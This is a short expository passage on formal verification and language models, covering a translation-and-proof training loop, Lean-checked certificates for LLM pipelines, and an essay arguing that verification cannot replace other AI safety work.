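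Language models can help write specifications, but a mistranslation may be hard to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop in which one model turns ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and another tries to prove them. The loop accepts a translation if the statement is provable and as useful in other proofs as the original. Passing both tests is reasonable evidence that a translation is correct, but it can pass and still differ from what the original author meant.

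*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to systems built around language models. It uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A certificate counts as valid only if Lean's small core program accepts it and it passes a further audit. As with Marabou's proof trees, the user must trust the checker but not the program that found the proof.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. One reason is that a company offering only verified tools would struggle to compete with general-purpose models. Another is that many things people ask those models for, such as advice about an illness or a summary of a political dispute, have no formal statement to prove.
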